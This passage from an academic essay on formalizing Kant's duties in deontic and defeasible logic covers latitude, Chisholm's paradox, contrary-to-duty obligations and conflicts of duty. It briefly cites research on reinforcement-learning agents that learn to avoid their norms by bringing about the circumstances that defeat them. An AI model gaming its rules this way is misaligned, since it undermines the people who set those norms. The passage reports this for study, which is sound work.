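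At least on Galvin's reading, an imperfect duty requires you to answer some calls for help but lets you turn others down. The defeasible rule is stricter, because it requires you to answer each call unless something defeats the duty. Having to answer some calls does not imply having to answer this one, so under an imperfect duty you can decline it without any defeat. The imperfect duty is more like owing dinner to one twin or the other, on Horty's stricter definition of "ought".

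One could try to add the latitude as a permission. A permission to decline a call, ranked above Help, would let you decline all ten. A narrower rule might let you decline if you have already helped someone this week. The narrower rule works logically, but it turns latitude into a quota, and somebody has to choose the number, which Kant leaves open.

The proposal to make imperfect duties defeasible rests on a confusion between latitude and defeasibility. A duty with latitude can also be strict. "You must help someone at some time" could hold without exception, and you would break it only by never helping anyone. Your promise to meet Emma for lunch gives you no latitude, but a stronger duty can defeat it.

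### Olson's proof that one must help someone

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, separates the two kinds of duty differently. The logic tests maxims, which here include an act and a purpose but not the circumstances. It follows the interpretation of Kant that Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim.

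Olson's main character, Karli, considers making a false promise to her friend Jan to get money for travel. The proof's background facts are that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise to repay gets the money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. She therefore wills a world in which somebody makes one, so nobody believes promises to repay and her own promise cannot get her the money. But in willing her maxim she also wills that her promise does get her the money. Because this is a contradiction, she may not act on the maxim.

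In another example, Karli wants time for leisure, so she decides never to help anyone. Everyone wants leisure, so in the world she wills, nobody helps anybody. Olson assumes that no one can live without some help from others, as infants or when they are ill. Karli has therefore willed a world in which she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she also wills that she is alive.

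The first contradiction is about whether the act achieves the purpose in the maxim, and Olson classes the resulting duty as perfect. The second is about being alive, which Karli needs in order to will anything, whatever her maxim, and the resulting duty is imperfect. The classification depends on how the maxim fails and doesn't indicate what could defeat the duty afterwards.

Olson derives from the second proof that Karli must help some agent or agents. This gets the latitude right, because it doesn't imply that she must help Jan, or help anyone today. But it also seems too weak. Olson describes imperfect duties as requiring an act "sometimes, and to some extent", but Karli could satisfy the formula by helping one person once. If she then refused every later request for help, she would hardly have made the happiness of others an end.

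Read literally, the formula also produces an odd duty to help someone for the sake of leisure. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, and Karli's maxim was to refuse help for the sake of leisure. Under Olson's definition, an imperfect duty also requires a person to adopt the end that the maxim contradicted, but here that end is staying alive. The happiness of others, the end Kant had in mind, does not appear in the proof.

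Kant's remark that love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbour also fits badly with a duty merely to help someone at some time. That duty requires so little that love of one's parents would rarely need to limit it. The remark makes more sense if each neighbour in need has a claim on you that only another duty can set aside. This is close to the defeasible rule and to the rigorist reading of Timmermann and Kleingeld.

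It supports the defeasible rule only in part. Kant is writing about maxims, and one maxim can limit another without two duties clashing on any particular day. A woman who spends most weekends with her parents, for example, has less time for her neighbours all year, even if no neighbour ever calls for help while she is with her parents. Kant also allows only duties to limit a maxim, whereas Nute's logic accepts defeaters such as "if you are tired, you may not have to help". Whoever writes the theory would have to exclude such defeaters.

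### A filter and a headcount

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, start from another of Kant's principles, which requires treating people as ends and never merely as means. They use neither strict nor defeasible rules. They say their goal is a principle that machines can use rather than an accurate interpretation of Kant, and they have implemented the principle in a Python library.

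Their model of a situation lists the available acts, what each act causes, which results are the agent's goals, and whom each act or result benefits or harms. An act treats people as ends if at least one of the agent's goals benefits them and none harms them. On the narrower of two definitions, it treats people as means if it affects them through something that helps bring about a goal. An act is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

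In their version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money forever. Borrowing the money affects Alice and brings about his goal, which harms her, so the act is forbidden. If Bob's goal were to pay for a friend's operation, the act would still be forbidden, because that goal does not benefit Alice.

The test doesn't forbid Bob from letting Alice drown. If he walks past, he isn't using her for anything, so rescuing her and walking on are both permitted. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle" for wide duties, which requires an agent to choose, among the permitted acts, one whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob must rescue Alice.

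The order of the two steps protects strict duties well. A forbidden act never reaches the second step, so no number of beneficiaries can make it right to deceive Alice, and no ranking is needed. But the second step removes nearly all latitude, because Bob may choose freely only between acts that benefit the same number of people. This is more demanding than the defeasible rule, since not even another duty lets him do less. The principle also considers only how many people benefit, not how much each of them gains. If cheering up two colleagues and saving one drowning stranger are both permitted, Bob has to cheer up the colleagues. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, preventing harm to as many people as possible, which would favour the rescue, but they do not say which condition would come first.

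They acknowledge that their model fails in one case. Bob could become a great artist but would prefer to be lazy. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to develop his talents, but laziness and art both benefit Bob and neither uses anyone, so the model cannot distinguish between them.

### Exceptions among the facts

A logic for Kant's test may need exceptions in its account of how the world works, as well as exceptions to duties. Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. But many people make false promises, and lenders still lend. Taken literally, the assumption implies that once anyone has made a false promise, no promise can get anyone a loan. An honest borrower who hopes to get money by promising to repay then also wills a contradiction, so the test forbids honest borrowing along with fraud.

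Olson sees the difficulty and credits Thomas Powers with pointing out that the practice of promising survives occasional defeats. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few" to the logic. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006), Powers considers using nonmonotonic logic for the common sense that Kant's test requires. In the earlier *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he worries that a bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, and suggests adding further rules to support it. A false promise is not self-contradictory, and it fails Kant's test only when we add a premise about how lenders behave.

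Two defaults would be enough for this. The first is that lenders normally believe promises to repay. The second, which is stronger, is that lenders do not believe these promises if everyone in need of money promises falsely. In a world with a few swindlers, only the first applies, and the honest borrower passes the test. When we imagine everyone making false promises, the second overrides the first, the promise no longer gets anyone a loan, and the maxim fails. Both defaults are about lenders, and neither creates an exception to the duty.

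The point about promising that Olson takes from Powers requires exceptions only in the facts, not in Kant's duties. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) write in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that ethical rules are commonly understood as default rules, which tolerate exceptions, and they summarise Powers as using Reiter's logic for conditions that defeat a maxim. A reader could easily take this to mean that the duties themselves have exceptions.

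Conclusions that rest on such facts can still change. Suppose lenders start to demand collateral and stop caring what borrowers promise. Universal false promising might then leave loans as easy to get as before, and the maxim might pass Olson's version of the test. Somebody who learns this should withdraw the conclusion that the maxim is forbidden, but because this argument for the duty no longer works, not because the duty has given way to something else.

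Defeasible logic doesn't keep these apart very well. For example, the strict rule "if a maxim fails the test, you must not act on it" behaves like a defeasible one if the only evidence that the maxim fails comes from a default about lenders, because the rule's premise then has only a defeasible proof. A rule about a friend's operation could then block the prohibition, although the operation has nothing to do with whether lenders believe promises.

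A programmer could avoid this by running the test separately and entering the result as a strict rule. The friend's operation could then no longer affect the rule, but the news about collateral couldn't either until somebody reran the test. Powers also considers a machine that would revise its whole system of maxims when it adopts a new one. Dyoub and colleagues find it unclear how the machine would do this and note that Powers provided no implementation of these proposals.

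## Chisholm's unhelpful neighbour: duties that arise when a duty is broken

In the canal and the loan examples, a duty gave way because something defeated it. People also break duties that nothing has defeated, and they often acquire new duties by doing so. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a small example of this that standard deontic logic cannot handle:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
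2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four sentences could easily be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The duty not to tell the neighbours is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Four translations that fail

Let *g* stand for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them he is coming". The most natural translation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out, keeps each "ought" where the English sentence has it. It leads to a contradiction:

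1. O(*g*), because he ought to go.
2. O(if *g*, then *t*), because it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them.
3. O(*t*), because he goes in every acceptable world, and tells them in every acceptable world where he goes.
4. Not *g*, because he stays at home.
5. If not *g*, then O(not *t*), which is the duty that comes with staying at home.
6. O(not *t*), from the previous two lines.

He ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which standard deontic logic rules out. Dropping the principle that obligations never conflict would bring back the deontic explosion. It would also leave the logic implying a moral dilemma that the story doesn't contain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out.

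The other option is to move the "ought" in one or both of the conditional sentences.

| Duty to tell | Duty not to tell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(if *g*, then *t*) | If not *g*, then O(not *t*) | Contradiction |
| If *g*, then O(*t*) | If not *g*, then O(not *t*) | The duty to tell is redundant |
| O(if *g*, then *t*) | O(if not *g*, then not *t*) | The duty not to tell is redundant |
| If *g*, then O(*t*) | O(if not *g*, then not *t*) | Both are redundant |

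The redundancy arises because the logic's "if" makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Because the man does not go, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is automatically true, and so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". Similarly, because he goes in every acceptable world, it ought to be that if he does not go, he does not tell them, and also that if he does not go, he burns their house down.

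The translation in the second row is also faulty because it implies that he ought to go and that he ought not to tell them, and therefore that he ought to go without telling them. Logicians call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In the encyclopedia's example, you have broken a promise, and you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it.

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester added a harder example. You ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Suppose that Smith kills someone. Then he ought to kill gently, and since killing gently entails killing, he ought to kill. Timing might solve Chisholm's case, because the duty not to tell could begin when it is too late to go. Prakken and Sergot, who work on the logic of law, point out that this doesn't help with Forrester's murderer, who breaks one rule and follows the other at the same moment. Treating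 the condition as a state of affairs and the duty as an act doesn't help either, since here both are acts. In another of their examples, both are states. A holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

### Ranking the alternatives

Standard deontic logic divides possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the unacceptable ones. In 1969 the philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking worlds from better to worse instead. Lennart Åqvist later developed the idea into a family of logics, the weakest of which is system E. *Åqvist’s Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2019) defines the system's central formula, O(*B*/*A*), read "if *A*, then *B* is obligatory", as true when *B* holds in all the best worlds where *A* holds.

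For Chisholm's man, the ranking could be:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

In the best world he goes, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so he ought to tell them if he goes. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so he ought not to tell them if he stays. The four sentences are consistent, and a different ranking could make any one of the three duties false while leaving the others true. Forrester's case also works if we rank not killing above killing gently and killing gently above killing brutally.

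It is less clear what the man should do about the telephone. Unconditionally, he ought to go and to tell them he is coming. Given that he stays, he ought not to tell them. He is staying, but system E does not let us conclude from this that he unconditionally ought not to tell them. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer discuss two quite different conditional operators that logicians have proposed for the paradox, and argue that each captures only part of how "ought" works. Hansson took the condition to be something already settled, which helps only if we know when the man's absence is settled.

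System E also has an axiom that *A* is obligatory given *A*. So, given that the man stays at home, he ought to stay at home. This is harmless if it means only that he stays at home in the best worlds where he stays at home, but it is strange as a claim about duty. We can see the breach only if we set the condition aside and compare what he does with his duty to go.

The ranking handles broken duties much better than conflicting ones. If *B* and not-*B* are both obligatory under the same condition, that condition has no best world, so system E makes everything obligatory under it. A stronger system, F, requires every possible condition to have a best world. Parent and Benzmüller (2024) explain in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* that this requirement rules out such conflicts.

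### When the man has made up his mind

José Carmo and Andrew Jones give a more detailed account of what is settled. Their logic distinguishes what is fixed given people's decisions from what would be fixed whatever they decided. If the man has decided to stay at home, but his car is outside and he could still go, his absence is fixed only in the first sense.

The logic has two kinds of unconditional obligation. Ideal obligations depend on what is possible whatever the man decides, and actual obligations depend on what is still possible given his decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this distinction to a broken promise, and Chisholm's case has the same structure. The man ideally ought to go and tell his neighbours, but because he has decided not to go, he actually ought not to tell them. These obligations don't contradict each other because they are of different kinds.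 The logic can still express that he has violated the duty to go, and it doesn't imply that he ought to go without telling them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could escape their obligations too easily. If only actual obligations are meant to guide action, the man can replace his duty to go with a duty not to say he is coming, just by deciding to stay at home. This would be a serious fault in a logic for strict duties, since letting a decision not to comply cancel a duty is hardly better than allowing an exception for inclination. One could reply that he keeps his duty to go until he can no longer go. But until then, a man who certainly won't go would also have an actual duty to telephone and say that he is coming, which would only make things worse for his neighbours.

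Carmo and Jones have revised their axioms several times, and the most recent version, from 2022, has a flaw. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows this with a student's exam grades:

1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, so it ought to be A or C.
2. If the grade is C or D, it ought to be C, so again it ought to be A or C.
3. Combining these, if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
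4. What is obligatory in a situation stays obligatory in any narrower situation where it is still possible. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C.
5. An A is no longer possible, so it ought to be a C.

A student who can't get an A therefore ought to get a C, even if a B is possible. A defender of strict duties would probably want the principle in the fourth line, because it keeps a duty in force for as long as someone can fulfil it. But "A or C" was obligatory among all four grades only because it included the A. System E avoids the problem because it bases the duty on the best remaining grade, which is B.

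Kjos-Hanssen also shows that if there are finitely many worlds, the strongest version of the 1997 system allows either no substantive obligations or exactly one forbidden world. Chisholm's man can break his duty to go in two ways, by staying at home in silence or by staying at home after saying that he is coming. A duty to go would forbid both worlds, so the system can't include that duty. Carmo and Jones's approach has nevertheless been influential. The computer scientist Lavanya Singh used a version of their logic to automate Kant's universal law test.

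### Chains of reparation

*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) combines a duty and its fallback into one norm. *A* ⊗ *B* means that *A* is obligatory, and if *A* fails, *B* repairs the failure. If one norm requires *A* and another requires *B* when *A* fails, a rule of the logic joins them into *A* ⊗ *B*. The chain can continue with a reparation for failing to do *B*, and so on.

A situation is ideal for a norm if nobody has violated it, sub-ideal if someone has violated the main duty but carried out a reparation, and non-ideal if they have fulfilled neither the main duty nor any of its reparations. In Chisholm's case, the logic produces the norm "go ⊗ do not tell them", alongside "if you go, tell them". If the man stays at home and says nothing, the situation is sub-ideal because his silence counts as a reparation, although it hardly repairs anything. If he stays at home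 after telling them he is coming, the situation is non-ideal.

Going to help without telling them first is also non-ideal by the same definitions, because the norms provide no reparation for it. Arriving unannounced therefore gets a worse grade than not helping at all. The grades depend on which reparations someone has written into the norms, so they are a poor measure of how bad a breach is. Adding "failing that, apologise when you arrive" would raise the grade of an unannounced visit.

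Governatori and Rotolo hold that a categorical norm admits no violations, so a norm with a reparation is not categorical. They also say that, from the point of view of the person it addresses, such a norm offers two options, to comply or to accept the sanction. This is plausible for some parking rules, but it doesn't fit Kant's duties, which are categorical because they bind people whatever they want, and which people still break. For example, requiring a borrower to confess to a false promise doesn't give the borrower a choice between honesty and confession.

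### The fence in the meadow

The three approaches agree that a duty still applies after someone breaks it. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) distinguish such violations from exceptions. Another conditional obligation can override an obligation and cancel it, whereas a violation only overshadows the obligation, which remains in force although the person now has something else to attend to.

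A logic can easily confuse the two. Suppose that the rules for holiday cottages are:

- There must be no fence.
- If the cottage is on the edge of a cliff, there must be a fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.

A programmer enters these rules with the common principle that a more specific rule overrides a general one that conflicts with it. The cliff rule then overrides the ban on fences, as it should. But the rule about white fences also overrides the ban, because it is more specific and a cottage cannot have both a white fence and no fence.

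Suppose that Ann has a white fence around her cottage on a cliff, and Ben has one around his cottage in a meadow. Ann did what the rules required, while Ben broke the ban on fences but at least made his fence white. In the programmer's logic, however, both have fulfilled every duty that still applies to them. It gives no reason to fine Ben or ask him to remove the fence, because the ban now applies only to people who don't have a fence.

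Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, made this objection to earlier treatments of breach that used nonmonotonic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Daniel Bonevac's solution, which reads "if" as a conditional that tolerates exceptions. In Chisholm's case, Bonevac's logic lets us conclude that the man ought not to tell his neighbours, but no longer that he ought to tell them. The duty to tell has disappeared, although it seems more accurate to say that he never put himself in a position to fulfil it. Horty's logic also lost a duty once the breach was among the facts. Defeasible logic doesn't have to lose the duty, as Governatori and colleagues showed with the customer who owes money for an order and has not paid.

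*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) gives a fairly simple way to tell exceptions from breaches. One rule can override another only if the two require incompatible things, the overriding rule has the more specific condition, and that condition can be met while obeying the other rule. The cliff rule can override the ban on fences because a cottage can stand on a cliff without having a fence. The rule about white fences cannot override the ban because it applies only when there is a fence, which already breaks the ban. For the same reason, "if you kill, kill gently" does not override "do not kill".

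Parent then ranks worlds both by how good they are and by how normal they are, an idea that goes back to Tan and van der Torre's *DefDiode* (1995). Ben's fence makes his world less good, but Ann's does not, because an overriding rule applies to her. To judge whether a duty holds, Parent compares only the most normal worlds relevant to it. Treating cliffs as abnormal allows the general ban on fences to stay in the theory despite its exception.

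This test does not detect exceptions that someone arranges on purpose. For example, Ben could choose a plot on a cliff because he wants a fence. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a related problem, norm avoidance, in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent may learn to get around its norms, for example by bringing about the circumstances that defeat them. Whether this is objectionable depends on why the exception exists, which the form of the rule does not determine.

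### What computers have checked

The contradiction in standard deontic logic is undisputed, and researchers have used computers to check many results about the alternatives. Benzmüller and colleagues translated system E into Isabelle/HOL, a program that constructs and checks proofs. They proved that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid, so people can use Isabelle to reason about conditional duties. Parent and Benzmüller used it to verify automatically that certain properties of the ranking guarantee certain axioms, though not the converse. Kjos-Hanssen verified the results about Carmo and Jones's systems in Lean, another such program.

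These proofs establish what follows from a set of axioms. They can show that a set is unsuitable, as with the student's C, but not which logic gives the right account of duty. Catharine Saint Croix and Thomason, the reviewer of Horty's book, argued in 2014 that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. One is that the meaning of an unconditional "ought" depends on context, and another is how to represent conditional oughts.

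Won (2021) argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that the trouble arises because "ought" is used both to state a rule and to judge what someone should do. The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, similarly distinguished reasoning about what is ideal from reasoning about what to do in the real world, and doubted that one logic could do both unless it kept them in separate parts. Carmo and Jones seem to attempt this separation with their two kinds of obligation. According to the encyclopedia, "ought" has no such ambiguity, and the two obligations differ only in when they are in force.

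Among newer proposals, Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) use conditionals with three truth values instead of two. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats obligations as constraints in a logic program and avoids the paradox by letting other considerations pre-empt them. Any proposal of this kind has to be checked against Ben's fence, because a program that pre-empts a constraint may keep no record that anyone violated it.

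### A second duty behind a strict one

In a ranking of worlds, rules for people who break a duty do not give them permission to break it. Someone who thinks the duty is strict may hesitate to write such rules because they can look like permission. But whether the man ought to go depends only on the best worlds. However we rank the others to say what he should do if he stays at home, or if he stays at home and has already telephoned, he still ought to go. An exception, by contrast, changes which worlds are best in some situation where he could have complied.

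In the loan example, we can likewise supplement the strict rule against false promises with a second one: if you have made a false promise, you must tell the lender the truth. The second rule never conflicts with the first, because it applies only after you break the first. If you do, the theory still implies that you must not make false promises, but also that you must now tell the lender the truth. It contains the fact that you made a false promise, so it still records the breach. The duty not to lie could have the same structure.

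This makes strictness more practical for a machine than it might seem. A machine with only a list of absolute prohibitions has no instructions for what to do after it breaks one, perhaps by mistake. Its designers can add duties to stop, report the breach and repair the damage, and can let other people add more, without giving anyone the power to weaken the prohibitions. They must make sure the machine doesn't treat its own plan to break a prohibition as a settled fact. As long as it can still comply, it should, just as a borrower who has not yet made the false promise should refrain from making it instead of planning to confess.

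## A son who learns of his father's treason: whether duties can conflict

Chisholm's man could have done everything he ought to do but chose not to. Other people seem to have duties that they cannot all fulfil. In a note to his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant describes a man who can save the state from a catastrophe only by betraying his own father. Kant calls preserving the state an absolute duty and preserving the individual a merely relative one, though the German words are closer to "unconditional" and "conditional". He says that the son may be extremely unwilling to denounce his father but is compelled to by moral necessity.

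Kant explains in brackets that the relative duty applies only if the individual is not "guilty of a crime against the state". A father who plots treason is guilty of such a crime, so on Kant's explanation the son has no duty to protect him. That leaves no duty for the absolute duty to outrank, although the passage seems to rank two. Kant nevertheless presents the case as a conflict of duties, and four years later he denied that duties ever conflict.

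### Colliding grounds

Kant denies in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that duties can conflict. He argues that a duty expresses the practical necessity of an action. Two opposed rules cannot both be necessary, so if a person has a duty to follow one, following the other is contrary to duty. But a person can have two grounds of obligation, considerations that each favor an obligation, though one or the other is not sufficient to bind him. When these grounds conflict, Kant says, the stronger ground prevails. He rejects the formula that the stronger *obligation* prevails, which would imply that the person had two obligations.

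As it stands, the argument covers only pairs such as "hand him over" and "do not hand him over", which clash in any circumstances. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, distinguishes these from commands that clash only because of how the world happens to be. "Don't eat" and "don't starve", for example, are incompatible only until doctors find another way to keep people alive. Saving the state and protecting one's father are normally compatible too, so the argument needs a further step. Let *s* stand for "the son saves the state" and *p* for "the son protects his father":

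1. O(*s*).
2. O(*p*).
3. As things are, he can save the state only by not protecting his father.
4. O(not *p*), because if something ought to be, whatever it requires ought to be too.
5. O(*p*) and O(not *p*), which Kant rules out.

Anyone who accepts the fourth line has to give up the first or the second. Kant can say that the son has a ground for each action but a duty to do only one. Wright instead interprets the denial that duties can conflict as a demand that lawmakers keep enforceable laws consistent.

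### The case as two defaults

Horty's default logic fits Kant's distinction closely. Suppose that grounds are the premises of triggered defaults, and that a duty is whatever every extension contains. The son's case then needs two defaults:

- **State:** if handing your father over would save the state, hand him over.
- **Father:** if he is your father, do not hand him over.

The facts are that the man is his father and that handing him over would save the state. If State ranks above Father, there is one extension, as in the canal case, and in it the son hands his father over. Father is still triggered but does not bind him. Kant calls such reasons *rationes obligandi non obligantes*, or grounds of obligation that do not obligate.

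On this reading, duties cannot conflict, because every extension would have to contain both an action and its negation, and Horty's extensions are consistent as long as the facts are. The programmer must also make sure that the theory has at least one extension. Otherwise, every statement trivially belongs to "every extension", and everything becomes a duty.

A programmer could also get Kant's result without ranking State above Father, and Kant's remark about guilt suggests two ways to do so. One is to add the father's innocence to the condition of Father. The other is to leave Father unchanged and add a default that excludes it if the father has committed a crime against the state. In the table, a tie means that the theory has two extensions.

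| Situation | State ranked above Father | Innocence in Father's condition | Guilt excludes Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father guilty, state in danger | Hand him over | Hand him over | Hand him over |
| Father guilty, danger already past | Do not hand him over | No duty either way | No duty either way |
| Father innocent, but handing him over would save the state | Hand him over | Tie | Tie |
| Guilt unknown, state in danger | Hand him over | Hand him over | Tie |

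The three theories agree about Kant's own case but disagree about an innocent father, such as one whom an enemy demands in exchange for peace. Calling the preservation of the state "absolute" suggests that the son should hand him over. Against this, Salam quotes Kant's discussion of doctors who propose sparing a condemned criminal if he agrees to dangerous experiments. The commonwealth would benefit, but Kant thinks a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice. It would be odd if the state could not bargain over a guilty man's punishment but could sacrifice an innocent man. The cases do differ, since the doctors offer new knowledge, not the survival of the state. Still, Kant's remark about guilt supports a condition or an exclusion more than a ranking.

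If nobody knows whether the father is guilty, a rule that applies only if he is innocent doesn't protect him, as with the rule about undeserved pain. If guilt instead excludes Father, then Father stays in force while guilt is unknown. But if the son is careful and disregards weak evidence of guilt, Father comes back into force and the tie returns. As Thomason describes, a reasoner who refuses to use weak defaults may have to accept conclusions that a less sceptical one would reject. Logicians call this effect reinstatement.

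Both theories also give lawmakers some power over the son's duty. Whoever defines crimes against the state decides when a father loses his protection, and a despot could make criticism of the government such a crime. Kant would presumably object, since in the same essay he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights and counts a law as unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. A programmer who wanted to guard against such abuse would have to add a test for unjust laws to the theory.

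### What makes a ground stronger

Ross would expect the son to study the situation and judge which duty is more pressing. Salam argues that Kant ranks grounds by kind instead, so that the ground of a perfect duty always prevails over the ground of an imperfect one. The passage on colliding duties doesn't settle whether Kant ranks them this way, and he leaves some hard questions about suicide for the sake of others unanswered. Evidence for this ranking has to come from elsewhere, such as the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant contrasts what other people's needs require of us, which is merely a ground of obligation, with what their rights require, which is in fact obligatory.

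Notes from Kant's lectures contain two examples. In the first, a friend who has been kind to you falls into distress, but you have set your money aside to repay a rich creditor who could easily wait. Kant still thinks you must repay the debt, because it "binds absolutely". In the second, a witness can tell the truth only by harming his father, and filial duty gives way to truthfulness. Kant doesn't mention a crime against the state in the second example, so the exception for treason does not seem to explain the result.

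The rich creditor is the best evidence that Kant does not weigh grounds against each other. Nair and Horty point out that one consideration can weaken a reason without removing it, as when you learn that a witness has poor eyesight. If Kant were weighing grounds, the creditor's wealth should make the debt at least a little less pressing, and a sufficiently desperate friend should come first, but Kant accepts neither conclusion.

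A priority order on defaults suits a ranking of duties by kind well. A programmer can rank paying debts above helping friends once and for all, whereas Ross would need the order to change with the circumstances. But the order is transitive, so it can include rankings that nobody chose. If someone tries to give people latitude by ranking "if you are tired, rest" above "if a friend is in need, help", and then ranks paying debts above resting, paying debts will also outrank helping.

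Salam considers the same inference as an argument for Kant's ranking and rejects it. Kant's claim that people *may* sometimes follow an inclination instead of helping does not imply that inclination is a stronger reason than the duty to help. Even that permission is disputed, and Wilson (2017) places Thomas Hill on the latitudinal side, which accepts it, and Barbara Herman and Timmermann on the rigorist side. On either reading, being tired is not a ground of obligation. If the defaults represent grounds, they should not include "if you are tired, rest", and a programmer who agrees with Hill should write the latitude as a permission.

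The logic has more trouble with conflicts among three grounds. Salam notes that three duties can be jointly incompatible even if any two are compatible. Suppose that you owe fifty pounds to each of two creditors, a friend needs fifty pounds, and you have a hundred. Kant would presumably want you to pay both debts. But Horty's test for defeat compares only two conclusions at a time, and no two of these payments contradict each other. The theory therefore has three extensions, one for each pair of payments, and in two of them you help your friend and leave a creditor unpaid. To prevent this, someone has to add a default for paying both creditors and not helping the friend, and rank it above the default for helping.

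A good reason for the ranking is harder to find. Salam reports that Timmermann finds one in the universal law test. We cannot conceive of false promising as a universal law, so we cannot will it as one either, and the maxim fails in two ways. A maxim of never helping fails in only one, because we can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot will it. Salam replies that a person shot through the heart twice is no more dead than a person shot once. This is a good reply, because the test only rules maxims out and does not grade them. Salam also imagines someone who can either repay a penny to a rich person or give a million pounds to the poor, but not both, and a fixed ranking favours repaying the penny.

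Salam proposes that perfect duties sometimes override imperfect ones, and that the agent is free to choose in all other conflicts between the two kinds. Horty's order can represent this because it may leave two defaults unranked, though someone still has to decide which pairs to rank.

### When neither ground is stronger

Suppose the father is innocent and nothing ranks State above Father. If a duty needed support from only one extension, the son would have two contradictory duties, which Kant excludes. If it needed support from both, he would have less guidance than the man with the twins, who at least has a duty to dine with one of them. The son's extensions share only the conclusion that he either hands his father over or doesn't.

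Interpreters disagree about whether Kantian ethics allows a person to have two incompatible duties. Alan Donagan thought it does, but only through the person's own wrongdoing, as when someone knowingly makes two incompatible promises. On his view, a moral code may still be consistent for anyone who obeys it. Hill rejects even this exception. He thinks moral theory may have a gap in a tragic conflict and identify no better option, but that this doesn't make every option wrong. The son with the innocent father is in much the same position if duties need support from every extension.

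Onora O'Neill defended Kant by describing several ways to avoid moral conflicts, but she accepted that people cannot always avoid them. She seems to conclude that Kant overlooked an important fact about our situation. Salam disagrees, because Kant denies only that "oughts" conflict and can accept any number of conflicts between the considerations behind them. This adequately defends the passage, but it does not help the son decide what to do.

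*Kant on Moral Dilemmas* (2022) argues that Kantians both can and should accept genuine dilemmas. The usual obstacle is the principle that ought implies can. The son cannot both save the state and protect his father, so on this principle it is false that he ought to do both. The article draws on theories of oppression to argue that dilemmas are particularly likely to affect people who are already vulnerable. That is a reason to care whether dilemmas exist, but a defender of "ought implies can" could agree that these people are especially at risk and describe them as facing terrible choices between conflicting grounds.

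Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, takes no position on whether dilemmas exist. He compares deliberation with Kant's account of science. Scientists assume that their knowledge can form a unified whole, and finding theories that don't fit together does not refute that assumption. People who deliberate likewise assume that there is an answer and try to find it. This suggests that when the son's reasons support two extensions, he should look for further grounds, or for a reason to rank the ones he has, before concluding that he faces a dilemma, though he may run out of time.

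### What the son still owes

If State merely outranks Father, the son still has a reason to protect his father after handing him over, just as the promise to Emma remained a reason after the rescue. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas*, relies on defeated grounds persisting in this way. He denies that Kant has room for genuine dilemmas, but he takes a defeated ground to be a valid argument that the agent correctly judges to apply. Such a ground can therefore explain both the agent's regret and what remains for him to do.

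If the father's guilt puts him outside the rule's condition, or excludes the rule, the son no longer has that reason to protect him. We can't tell which account is right from the son's unwillingness to denounce his father, since he would be unwilling to harm someone he loves whether or not he had a duty to protect him.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that guilt and regret after such a choice show that the agent really had two obligations. Cholbi points to Ross's broken promise as a case in which someone owes amends although we need not think he faced a dilemma, so a defeated ground seems to be enough for owing amends. Cholbi explains the self-reproach instead as a response to falling short of the ideal that deliberation should reach an answer.

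In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman doubts that a person who chooses the right option is "one and done" until the next choice. She understands a duty as a principle that guides deliberation by a value. This makes it easier to see why the son's concern for his father should not end with the denunciation. The son might have to find his father a lawyer or visit him in prison. Like the apology to Emma, each of these needs its own default, and a programmer who thinks only about whether to denounce the father will probably leave them out.

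### Perfect duties as mere grounds

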